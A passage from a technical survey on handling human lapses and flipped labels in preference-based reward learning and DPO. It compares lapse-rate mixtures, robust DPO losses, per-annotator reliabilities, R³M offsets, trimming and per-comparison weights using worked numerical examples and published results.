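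Lapses can also affect which kind of feedback a learner asks for. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person is precise, but less informative when she is noisy. A learner that assumed the same beta for all kinds of feedback often asked for the wrong kind. In one case, where comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, using the right beta to choose the questions mattered more than using it to interpret the answers.

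A single lapse can distort an estimate of beta from a short calibration. Suppose a rater's true beta is 1, and a learner estimates it from 20 of her comparisons, each with a known reward difference of 5. If she gets them all right, the fitted beta has no upper limit. If she gets one wrong, it is 0.59. She gets at least one wrong in 28% of such calibrations, compared with 13% if she never lapsed. After an error, the learner will give her comparisons too little weight, and may use a kind of feedback that she gives less well.

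A learner can protect itself against large mistakes by asking a few questions whose answers it believes it already knows, including a repeat of the first question or two. Each takes little time, and the learner gains more from a surprising answer to one of them than from another answer near the middle of the range.

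## Estimating an error rate for a dataset or an annotator

A learner that allows for lapses needs a lapse rate. The simplest choice is a single rate for the whole data set. Other methods estimate a separate rate for each person from their answers.

### Ten per cent for everyone

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on contractors' comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. The contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The reward model assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered uniformly at random, which is the lapse-rate mixture with ε at 10% and an error floor of 5%. They reasoned that raters have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward, but they gave no measurement to support the 10%.

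Christiano and colleagues list the 10% term among several changes that had helped in early experiments, but none of their published ablations removed only that term. An ablation changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. They ran six, with one change in each: they asked random questions instead of informative ones, used one reward model instead of several, collected labels only at the start, weakened the regularisation, showed single frames instead of clips, or fitted true scores instead of comparisons.

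Christiano and colleagues also did many runs in which an artificial judge replaced the contractors and always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Those runs suggest that assuming a 10% lapse rate does little harm when nobody lapses, but they cannot show that it helps when people do. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of judge labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer judge labels. The researchers list human error as one possible reason for the gap, along with inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.

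Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the error term to stop the reward model from overfitting to mistaken labels. They used 0.9 · P + 0.05, where P is the Boltzmann probability. Their annotators erred in 5 to 10% of comparisons. In separate runs with an artificial judge, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a varying share of the comparisons. Error rates like those of the annotators made little difference in most of the nine games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Because the runs varied the number of wrong labels but not the assumed error rate, they show how much noise the whole method tolerates but not how much of that tolerance comes from the error term.

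The observed error rate of 5 to 10% covers both easy and hard comparisons, so it does not confirm an error floor of 5%. If some of the mistakes came from annotators being unsure which of two similar clips was better, the floor was lower than the observed rate.

### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the later work on wrong labels concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. In ordinary RLHF, a developer who trains a chatbot to score well on the fitted reward adds a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. For any given reward, the best chatbot under that penalty has a known form. It gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where k is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

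gap = k · [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

where π(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability before training. (Papers on DPO write β for k, but it is not the rationality parameter.) DPO puts this gap into the Boltzmann formula and adjusts the chatbot directly until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The separate reward model disappears, but the Boltzmann assumption about costly errors stays.

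### Three corrections for flipped labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that with probability f the record shows the opposite of the person's choice. A lapse rate of ε corresponds to f = ε/2, the error floor. Let g be the fitted gap in favour of the answer labelled better, so g is negative when the label contradicts the fit. The table shows the loss each method minimises and its pull on the gap when f is 10% and the fitted gap is 5. A positive pull moves the gap in the direction the label favours.

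| Method | Loss on one label | Pull, label contradicts the fit (g = −5) | Pull, label agrees with the fit (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −ln σ(g) | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Flip inside the logarithm | −ln[(1 − f) · σ(g) + f · σ(−g)] | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − f) · ln σ(g) − f · ln σ(−g) | 0.89 | −0.09 |
| Unbiased loss | [−(1 − f) · ln σ(g) + f · ln σ(−g)] / (1 − 2f) | 1.12 | 0.13 |

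Putting the flip inside the logarithm gives the lapse-rate mixture in different notation. It adds the probabilities of the two ways the label could have arisen, as a correct record of one choice or a flipped record of the other, and takes the logarithm of the total. Label smoothing instead averages the losses for the two possible labels, for example with weights of 90% and 10%. Eric Mitchell proposed this version in 2023 as conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues' proposal, robust DPO, subtracts the loss of the opposite label and rescales the result, so that its average over random flips equals the plain loss on clean labels.

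All three methods allow for noise, but only the flip inside the logarithm reduces the pull of an outlier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, compared with the plain loss, smoothing lowers a label's pull by f and the unbiased loss raises it by f / (1 − 2f), whether the label fits well or looks like a misclick.

Label smoothing limits a model's confidence. The gradient of its loss falls to zero when σ(−g) equals f, which happens at a gap g of ln(9), or about 2.2, when f is 10%. Above that gap, even a label that agrees with the model reduces the gap. This is useful when a large neural network sees each pair only once, because plain DPO would reward it for widening the gap on every pair it memorises, including the mislabelled ones.

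The unbiased loss corrects for flipped labels on average, across many labels. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 5 and 10% of labels are flipped. Of 1,000 labels, about 895 favour the better answer and 105 the worse one. Under plain DPO with the fitted gap at 5, the labels for the better answer push the gap up by a total of 6 and those for the worse answer push it down by 105, so the gap shrinks. Under the unbiased loss, each label for the better answer pushes by 0.13 and each label for the worse one by 1.12. Both are larger than under plain DPO, but the two totals are now equal at about 118, so the gap stays at 5.

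With many labels at each gap and 10% flips, the methods settle at these fitted gaps:

| True gap | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Flip inside the logarithm, or unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 10 |

Label smoothing moves the fit further from the truth than no correction, because the data already contain flipped labels and smoothing has the effect of adding more. It can help when a model is overconfident, but it cannot recover how much worse a dangerous answer is than a dull one.

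Putting the flip inside the logarithm gives the exact negative log-likelihood under the noise that Chowdhury and colleagues assume, so minimizing this loss recovers the true gap, given the right f and enough data. They correctly object that the loss is biased as well, since its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels, but this bias does not carry over to the fit.

In their main experiment, a small language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. After 1,000 training steps, the average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 with clean labels. With noisy labels it was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the unbiased loss. When they trained a separate reward model on noisy labels instead, the scores were 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing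 therefore lowered the score with DPO but raised it with a separate reward model. On Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless conversations, with f set to 10%, training improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51% with the unbiased loss, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with smoothing.

The unbiased loss does well in these tests, but they do not include the loss that puts the flip inside the logarithm. The flips in the film-review test are also independent and evenly spread, exactly as the unbiased loss assumes. Raters would have a flip rate of 40% if they answered 80% of questions at random, which is much higher than the rate for a careful person who sometimes misclicks. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory implies that, at a flip rate of f, their method needs about 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many labels as plain DPO needs with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many when f is 10% and 25 times as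 many when f is 40%.

### A reliability for each annotator

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the flip probability f inside the logarithm and uses expectation–maximisation to estimate a separate reliability, 1 − f, for each annotator. The algorithm uses the current fit to calculate the probability that each label is correct, trains the language model with these probabilities as weights, sets each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over their labels, and repeats.

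Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs, each with a fitted gap of 5, and contradicts the fit on ten of them. If her reliability starts at 0.80, a contradicting label has a 2.6% chance of being correct and an agreeing one 99.8%. Averaging these probabilities over the 100 labels gives a new reliability of 0.901, and repeating the update converges to 0.905. The estimate ends slightly above 0.90 because a few of the ten contradictions could be ordinary variation in her choices rather than errors.

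Cao and colleagues prove that the cycle finds the true reliabilities if the data are unlimited, the language model's preference probabilities are exactly right, and the pairs are not all evenly matched. In practice, training estimates the gaps between answers and the reliabilities together, so errors in one affect the other. For example, a rater who never lapses picks the worse of two answers 12% of the time when the gap between them is 2. If the model estimates that gap at 5, it will count most of these choices as flips and estimate her f at 11%.

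In experiments with two base models and four training methods, the approach generally raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, with gains of up to 7 percentage points. It also improved results on a data set with several real annotators.

Guessing alone cannot push a rater's reliability below one half, since a rater who always guesses is right half the time. A very low value may mean that she kept marking the worse answer after the instructions changed, like the rater in the earlier example of a mode error. Then the method is right to reverse her labels. But it may also mean that she disagrees with the majority, in which case the method counts her sincere preferences as evidence for the answers she rejected.

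*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the single reliability with a table for each annotator. Some entries capture systematic errors or biases, so the table can represent an annotator who errs mostly in one direction. The method learns the tables from conflicting judgements by several people, and it too assumes that there is one true preference behind those judgements.

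### Inferring attention from the chatbots a user prefers

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. OpenAI cannot plant questions with known answers, because users write the questions, and it cannot ask users to judge the same pair again. *Users as Annotators* instead has two different chatbots write the answers. Attentive users should favour the better chatbot, while careless users should choose each about equally often.

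If chatbot A gives the better answer in a share μ (mu) of cases, the model predicts that a user picks A with probability

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

where η (eta) is her attentiveness, or 1 minus her lapse rate. The computer needs only the record of which chatbot each user chose. Expectation–maximisation estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, and Bayes' rule then gives the likely attentiveness of each one.

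Choices alone don't determine η and μ separately. A fully attentive user facing a chatbot that wins 60% of the time picks it just as often as a user with an η of 0.2 facing one that always wins. The paper therefore assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggests estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen pairs. The second assumption is less plausible. If a chatbot wins 98% of the time in general but only 60% of the time on one attentive user's simple questions, her choices look like those of someone who reads one question in five. When μ varies, the paper suggests grouping users or taking their questions into account.

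In the main tests, 400 simulated users each made 50 choices between two answers. A reward model played the attentive user and always chose the answer it scored higher, so attentive choices did not vary randomly. The paper then dropped the 20% of users with the lowest inferred attentiveness and trained a chatbot with DPO on the remaining users' choices. The table gives the trained chatbot's win rate against its earlier version for each of three pairs of chatbots used to write the answers.

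| Answering chatbots | μ | All users | Least attentive dropped, as inferred | Least attentive dropped, true attentiveness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method works only when the chatbots differ in quality. Over 50 answers, a user with an η of 0.98 picks the better chatbot about 49 times when μ is 98%, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it about 30 times. When μ is 74%, the numbers are 37 and 27, close enough that chance can make some users hard to tell apart. However, a wide difference in quality may make the data less useful for training, since earlier work suggests that DPO learns less from pairs in which one answer is very poor. How many users to drop depends on the population, because dropping many leaves too little data when most people are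 attentive.

The method can identify people who hardly read, but it cannot identify people who rarely lapse. Even when μ is 98%, telling a user with 2% lapses from one with none would take about 1,500 answers at a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. The tests also cannot show how well the model describes real users, because the simulated users follow the same model that the computer fits.

### Random labels on a seven-point scale

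Some datasets record how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fit a reward model to labels from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). Their model adds logistic noise to the difference in reward between two answers, and the label depends on where the result falls among a set of learned thresholds.

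To test its robustness, they replaced some training labels with labels drawn evenly from the seven levels, and measured how often the resulting model ranked pairs correctly on two benchmarks.

| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. That holds for RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the error rate rose from 15.7% to 19.6%, a quarter more mistakes. The damage is still modest, partly because only three of the seven levels point the wrong way on a pair with a clear winner, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of the labels on such pairs. Both benchmarks also check only which answer gets the higher reward, and lapses that favor neither answer mostly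 shrink a preference without changing its direction.

The test does not show that graded labels protect against lapses, because no other method was tested with the same noise. Differences of a few points also mean little, since accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 62% with half the labels replaced and 72% with three quarters replaced. The model has no lapse term, and a label that contradicts a very large gap pulls with a strength close to 1, as under Boltzmann choice. With seven levels, an analyst could add a lapse term by replacing each probability P with (1 − ε) · P + ε/7.

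The same experiment also moved labels up or down by one level, as a rater with a slightly different idea of "better" might. Even when every label moved, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. Small errors of degree hardly hurt the ranking, so an overall noise rate that counts them together with random labels is a poor guide to the harm.

### Where the rate comes from

*ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise in 20 to 40% of preference labels, whether people or language models gave them. These figures are too high to use as f because they include ambiguous pairs, on which people disagree without anyone making a slip, and the Boltzmann formula already allows for inconsistent choices between close options. An f of 20% would mean that raters choose the bleach-and-ammonia answer at least one time in five.

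Very easy items measure the floor most directly, as in the vision experiments, and repeating an item to the same person reveals lapses only if the item is easy. Asking several people about the same items gives more, an idea that Dawid and Skene turned into a method in 1979. Suppose each pair has a right answer and three raters err independently. If rater i is right with probability aᵢ, raters i and j agree with probability

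1/2 + (2aᵢ − 1) · (2aⱼ − 1) / 2

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and 2 and 3 on 70%. The only accuracies above one half that fit these rates are 95%, 90% and 75% for raters 1, 2 and 3. Two raters would give only one equation for two unknowns, and a careful person paired with a careless one could agree as often as two middling people. Estimating accuracy from agreement fails if raters make the same mistakes, for example because they all believe a fluent but false answer. They then agree more often and look more accurate than they are. Most preference data sets also have only one label per pair, so a developer would have to collect overlapping labels on purpose.

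Chowdhury and colleagues treat f as known in their theory but tune it in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The held-out labels also contain flips. This is not a problem when the flip is inside the logarithm, because that loss is a likelihood and the right f is the one that best predicts the noisy labels. The smoothed and unbiased losses cannot be compared across values of f in this way, so a developer needs another standard for choosing f, such as clean labels from experts.

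### A rate that is too high or too low

The rater with 2% lapses has true weights of 10 for safety and 1 for style, and each of her pairs tests only one of them. With a great many answers, the lapse-rate mixture gives these weights, depending on the rate that the analyst assumes:

| Assumed lapse rate | Fitted safety weight | Fitted style weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 0.99 |
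| 1.9% | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| 2% (correct) | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | no limit | 1.11 |
| 20% | no limit | 1.28 |

The estimated safety weight depends almost entirely on the assumed error rate, but the style weight barely changes with it. Assuming a rate of 1%, half the true one, recovers little of the safety weight lost to lapses. At any assumed rate much above 2%, the rater makes fewer errors than the formula allows, and without regularisation the estimated safety weight would be infinite. Regularisation therefore determines the weight, which may be why the 10% rate assumed by Christiano and colleagues did no visible harm.

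The other corrections respond differently to an f that is too high. Label smoothing compresses large gaps further but stays stable, whereas the unbiased loss can keep falling without limit as the gap grows. If f is really 1% and the analyst assumes 10%, then about 990 of 1,000 safety pairs have right labels, and each pulls the gap up by at least 0.125. The other ten or so have wrong labels, and each pulls it down by at most 1.125. The total upward pull is at least about 124 and the total downward pull is at most about 11, however large the gap becomes, so the loss has no minimum.

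Setting the error rate too high also makes the learner give too little weight to disagreement from raters who were paying attention. With ε at 20%, an answer that contradicts a gap of 2 has a pull of 0.43, about half its pull with ε at 2%.

The estimates depend less on the assumed error rate if the data also contain pairs of answers that are closer in value to the rater. For example, when the unsafe answer is nine style steps better, the rater prefers the safe one by only 1, and the assumed rate matters little at that gap. With such pairs included, a fit that wrongly sets the rate at 10% gives about 11.1 for safety and 1.11 for style, which is the correct ratio of 10:1.

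## Finding and discounting single bad choices

A lapse rate, even one fitted to each annotator, does not show which answers were mistakes. The lapse mixture gives each answer a probability of being a lapse, but only by assuming that people who lapse pick at random. Other methods drop that assumption and either attach an unknown quantity to every choice or delete some choices, so they can also handle errors whose pattern the analyst cannot describe in advance.

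### Errors of any kind

The statistician Peter Huber described such data in 1964. In his contamination model, most observations come from the distribution that the analyst assumes, P, and a small share ε comes from a distribution Q that may be anything at all:

observed data = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

The lapse mixture is the special case of contamination in which the questions stay the same and the answers in Q are coin tosses. Uniform lapses never reverse a preference, but contamination can, and this difference matters most for rare kinds of question. Suppose 100 of a rater's 10,000 pairs set a safe answer against a dangerous one. If she lapses at random on 2% of questions, she will get about one of the 100 wrong. Under 2% contamination, Q could consist entirely of safety pairs in which the dangerous answer won. The learner would then see about 98 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and could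 not tell from these data alone that she prefers safe answers.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) say in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that they use Huber's model, but theirs allows worse corruption. In their model, an attacker looks at the finished data set and then changes up to a share ε of the records, items as well as labels. This attacker could reverse all 100 safety answers and still have 100 changes left.

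### A reliability for every action

The oldest of the four main methods, from Zheng, Liu and Ni's *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014), is for demonstrations in which most actions are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong. It gives each action its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, which replaces beta in the Boltzmann formula. An action with α near 1 counts as usual. At α = 0 every action is equally probable, so the recorded one has no effect on the inferred reward.

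The learner does not know the reliabilities, so it needs a prior belief about them. Zheng and colleagues wanted one that puts most values at 1 and does not punish the occasional value near 0 too heavily. They wrote α = exp(−γ²) and gave γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The algorithm is a form of expectation–maximisation:

1. Given the current reward, estimate the expected reliability of each action. An action that loses a lot of reward gets a low one.
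2. Given the reliabilities, re-estimate the reward by a random walk through candidate rewards.
3. Repeat until the reward stops changing.

The first step has no exact solution. Zheng and colleagues approximate it by treating the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads, and report that the procedure usually converges within ten rounds.

Under plain Boltzmann choice, the worker's thumb slip added 20 units of log loss. If the prior density of γ is proportional to exp(−1.5 · |γ|) and she had two actions to choose from, lowering α to about 0.03 reduces the total to about 3.9 units, including the penalty for the unusual α. Averaged over the prior, the model is in effect heavy-tailed. The error rate at a large gap is roughly half the prior probability that α is below 1/gap. Under the Laplace prior, this rate falls more slowly than any power of the gap, and so more slowly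 than under Cauchy errors. Under a Gaussian prior on γ, it falls roughly as a power of the gap, like the tail of a t-distribution.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two priors on simulated journeys across grids, with 10% of the journeys nearly random. The Laplace version recovered the rewards and identified the bad journeys more accurately, and both versions beat a method that trusts every action. They then applied the methods to more than 3,000 taxi journeys over about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. In the training data, 10% of the journeys were by empty taxis or were detours that people had marked. On test journeys with passengers, the log loss of the Laplace version clustered around 0.04, so it gave the driver's actual turns a probability of about 96% on average. The other two methods did worse.

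In the grid tests each journey had a single reliability, and the taxi data also contain whole bad journeys, so neither test shows how well the method finds one slip in an otherwise good demonstration. It is also misleading to call the empty taxis noise, because the method learned to ignore drivers who were trying to find a passenger quickly, and their routes may have been excellent for that purpose.

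Some errors may not need this kind of correction. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) fitted an uncorrected model to 200 simulated journeys across a grid of 25 squares. The model still worked when the data included some random steps and some very bad journeys, but it worked less well when all the demonstrators shared a distortion.

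### An offset for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to comparisons. Their method, R³M, adds an unknown offset δ to the gap of each label:

P(label) = σ(gap + δ)

Here the gap is positive when the fitted reward agrees with the label. If the rater misclicks on the bleach question, the gap is −10, and an offset of 10 turns the label into an even bet. To stop the learner from explaining everything with offsets, R³M adds a penalty of λ · δ to the loss, with λ between 0 and 1. For a given reward, the best offset is

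δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

Whenever a label has a nonzero offset, its pull on the reward is λ. Huber's loss for ordinary regression limits outliers in the same way, by growing with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one. The Boltzmann log loss, though, already grows in proportion to a large gap, so R³M just lowers the slope from 1 to λ. With λ at 0.5, the pull of the misclick at a gap of 10 falls from about 1 to 0.5, whereas under the lapse mixture it falls to 0.004.

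R³M also affects sincere answers. At λ = 0.5, every label that contradicts the fit gets an offset. At λ = 0.1, labels that agree with the fit by less than 2.2 get one too. For the rater who misclicked after 20 close pairs, plain Boltzmann choice predicted 52% accuracy on those pairs instead of 85%. R³M predicts 62% at λ = 0.5, 85% at λ = 0.2 and 92% at λ = 0.1, so the result depends heavily on λ, which the analyst has to choose.

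Bukharin and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true reward as the data grow, provided that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. With s outliers among n labels, the squared error is at most of order s/n plus the usual statistical error. The condition holds if, for example, the number of outliers grows from 100 in 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a million. It fails for a rater who keeps lapsing on 2% of questions. The theorem sets the penalty so high that each unit of offset adds one unit of penalty but reduces the loss by less than one, so the best offsets are all zero. The guarantee therefore also covers the ordinary Boltzmann fit, and gives little support for using offsets.

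The experiments are more informative. The researchers trained simulated robots on labels that they computed from the true reward and then corrupted in several ways. The version most like serious slips reversed the labels of the pairs whose true rewards differed most. The table gives the average return relative to a robot trained on the true reward, first for the plain Boltzmann loss and then for R³M.

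| Task | About 6% of labels reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, usually by less than the standard deviation across the ten runs. Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels on the easiest pairs were reversed.

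On real comparisons, R³M combined with DPO raised a Llama 2 model's win rate over its starting point from 59.9% to 64.1% on a dialogue task and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. The language model Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest. With 800 test prompts per task, chance moves a win rate by about 1.7 points, so the four-point gains are probably real.

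### Keeping the labels that fit best

Trimming is simpler because it just removes the labels that fit worst. Mandal and colleagues look for the reward that makes the best-fitting share 1 − ε of the labels as probable as possible. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they alternate between keeping the labels that are most probable under the current reward and refitting the reward to those labels. They stop when the likelihood barely improves. Small changes to the resulting reward would not improve the fit much, but a very different reward might fit better.

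Trimming handles the misclick after 20 close pairs very well. The Boltzmann fit gives a weight of 0.07, at which the misclick has a probability of 33% and the rater's other wrong answers about 48%. Because the misclick is the least probable label even under this bad fit, a learner that drops one label in 21 drops the misclick, and refitting to the other 20 answers gives a weight of 1.73. A search under the lapse mixture could instead stop at 0.07.

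Trimming does less well on a large sample from the rater with 2% lapses, whose true weights are 10 for safety and 1 for style. Suppose that 10,000 pairs test safety and 10,000 test style:

| Method | Fitted safety weight | Fitted style weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Boltzmann | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| R³M, λ = 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| R³M, λ = 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Trimming 0.25% of labels | 5.3 | 0.98 |
| Trimming 1% | no limit | 1.01 |
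| Trimming 10% | no limit | 2.2 |
| Lapse mixture with the correct rate | 10 | 1 |

She made about 100 wrong choices in the safety pairs. Trimming removes these first, and after that nothing in the data limits the safety weight. Mandal and colleagues bound the weights, and that bound would then decide the result. Trimming more labels removes sincere choices between similar styles, which makes her seem to care more about style than she does. R³M raises both weights but estimates the ratio between them less accurately than the plain fit does. Offsets and trimming both treat an improbable label as an error, although the Boltzmann formula predicts that some improbable labels will occur. The lapse mixture compares the number of such labels with the number it predicts.

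Trimming does come with a guarantee that holds even if an attacker corrupts a constant share ε of the data. If the recorded behaviour covers every kind of situation well, the final system's loss of reward is nearly proportional to ε, up to factors that grow with the length of the task and the number of features. With thinner coverage, the loss grows with the square root or fourth root of ε. For an ε of 2%, these roots are about 14% and 38%. The analyst also has to supply ε.

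### A weight for every comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put a flip probability inside the logarithm, as the lapse mixture does, but give every comparison its own. If g is the fitted gap in favour of the reported choice, the probability of the label is

P(label) = w · σ(g) + (1 − w) · σ(−g)

A weight w of 1 gives the plain DPO loss. At w = 0.5 the label carries no information, and at w = 0 the learner treats the label as reversed.

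If every label has its own weight w, the data no longer constrain the reward. For any reward, the learner can set w to 1 wherever the label agrees and to 0 wherever it disagrees. Every label then counts as correct, and the learner can make the fit nearly perfect by enlarging the differences in reward. Luo and colleagues therefore penalize any weight below 1. The penalty rises steeply at first, so labels that agree with the fit, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. It then levels off, so the penalty for completely reversing a label is finite. R³M's penalty never levels off, and Luo and colleagues attribute the bias in its estimates to this.

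The algorithm starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between updating the weights and training the model. Training keeps widening the gaps, so a fixed threshold would flag more labels each time. To prevent this, the algorithm divides the gaps by a robust measure of their spread. With Luo and colleagues' settings for language models, a label that contradicts the fit by three of these units ends with a weight of about 0.57. If the gap itself is also 3, the label's pull falls from 0.95 to about 0.015, a much larger reduction than the weight alone suggests.

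They also prove a limit on how well anyone can tell from a single label whether it was reversed. Suppose the true gap is known, and reversed and correct labels are equally common. The best possible guess about whether a label is reversed is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is the Boltzmann error rate, because a sincere but unlikely answer looks the same in the data as a reversed one. Finding every reversed label in a data set of n comparisons requires gaps of at least about ln(n). For the 19,852 comparisons in their language experiment that is 9.9, so every pair would have to be as lopsided as the bleach question.

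One set of simulations reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5, and compared several methods. The last column shows how far the direction of the fitted weights is from that of the true weights.

| Method | Reversed labels found | Good labels flagged by mistake | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO loss | – | – | 0.150 |
| One flip rate for all labels, inside the logarithm | – | – | 0.093 |
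| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 0.095 |
| R³M-style offsets | 99% | 34.5% | 0.121 |
| A weight per comparison | 95% | 0.8% | 0.092 |
| Fit to the true labels | – | – | 0.078 |

Individual weights identify bad labels well, but they hardly improve the reward estimate over a single flip rate. When Luo and colleagues reversed labels at random, the relative errors were again close, at 0.381 for individual weights and 0.385 for the single rate. The weights had a clearer advantage when no labels were wrong, with an error of 0.178 compared with 0.311 for the single rate, which allowed for flips that had not happened. An analyst who mainly wants the reward can therefore use the lapse mixture with a well-chosen rate, while one who wants a list of labels to check has a reason to use trimming or weights.

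The results for language models are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues trained a small model after randomly reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels, and compared it with a baseline that plain DPO had trained on the unaltered labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, plain DPO's win rate against the baseline fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the win rate with individual weights was 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%. A method that only undid the damage should win about 50% of the time, so something else must contribute to the gain. The weights found only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half the labels they flagged were good. A rival method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections over good and bad labels alike and did equally well. Both methods probably benefit partly from limiting how closely the model fits its training data, which can help a model that overfits even when every label is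 right.

### Filtering while a robot learns

The same problem arises for robots that learn from comparisons while they practise. Researchers usually test such methods on simulated teachers because human labels are expensive. B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues released in 2021, includes several faulty teachers. One simulates forgetting the early part of each clip. Another has an error floor, meaning that it gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability however different the clips are. This second teacher is an easier test than the one in which Bukharin and colleagues reversed the clearest pairs, because its errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions.

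RIME, which Jie Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes labels from the training data when the current reward model gives them too low a probability. Because RIME uses a threshold instead of removing a fixed share of labels, as trimming does, the number removed can change during training. A poor reward model will remove the wrong labels, and the next model will learn from what is left. Cheng and colleagues therefore start the reward model from earlier training instead of from scratch.

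Bukharin and colleagues tried filtering text data in a single pass. They trained a model with DPO, dropped the pairs on which it disagreed with the labels by more than a threshold, and trained a second model on the rest. On summaries this raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6%, slightly more than R³M did. On dialogue it lowered the win rate from 59.9% to 55.1%. The dialogue labels they removed may have contained more information than error.

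### When the surprising choice is right

All these methods discount a choice because it contradicts the fitted reward, so they can discard correct choices when the reward is wrong. Suppose a learner starts from a reward fitted to chats in which longer answers usually won, and this reward scores the dangerous answer to the bleach question 10 higher than the safe one. The data contain 100 safety pairs among 10,000, and the rater picks the safe answer in 99 of them and misclicks once. If the learner trims 2% of the labels, it keeps the misclick but discards the 99 safe choices, because they are the least probable labels in the set, and refitting does not restore them.

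The same can happen with individual weights. Luo and colleagues' method needs the first fit to point in roughly the right direction. In an example they give where it does not, all the reversed labels come from one kind of question, so the first fit leans towards the wrong reward. Later rounds stay near that reward because the algorithm cannot distinguish a consistent group of errors from a consistent group of corrections.

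A minority view can also look like an error. Suppose 97 of 100 raters prefer a friendly tone by a reward gap of 5, and three prefer a blunt one by the same amount. A plain Boltzmann fit to all their answers gives a gap of 3.3 in favour of friendliness, which matches neither group but still reflects the minority's answers. If the learner trims 4% of the labels, it removes nearly all of the three raters' answers, and the fitted preference for friendliness grows without limit. Developers who want to serve both groups need a separate reward for each, and they cannot fit one for the smaller group after its answers have been deleted.

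Finally, a person may have a rare preference, as in the example of the empty taxis. Bukharin and colleagues describe another case, in which rewards change abruptly in some situations. R³M treats data from those situations as outliers. They concede that this does not improve learning there, though it helps everywhere else. That trade-off is good if those situations are unimportant, but safety rules often produce abrupt changes, because an answer that is fine in one context can be very bad in a slightly different one.

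### Asking again

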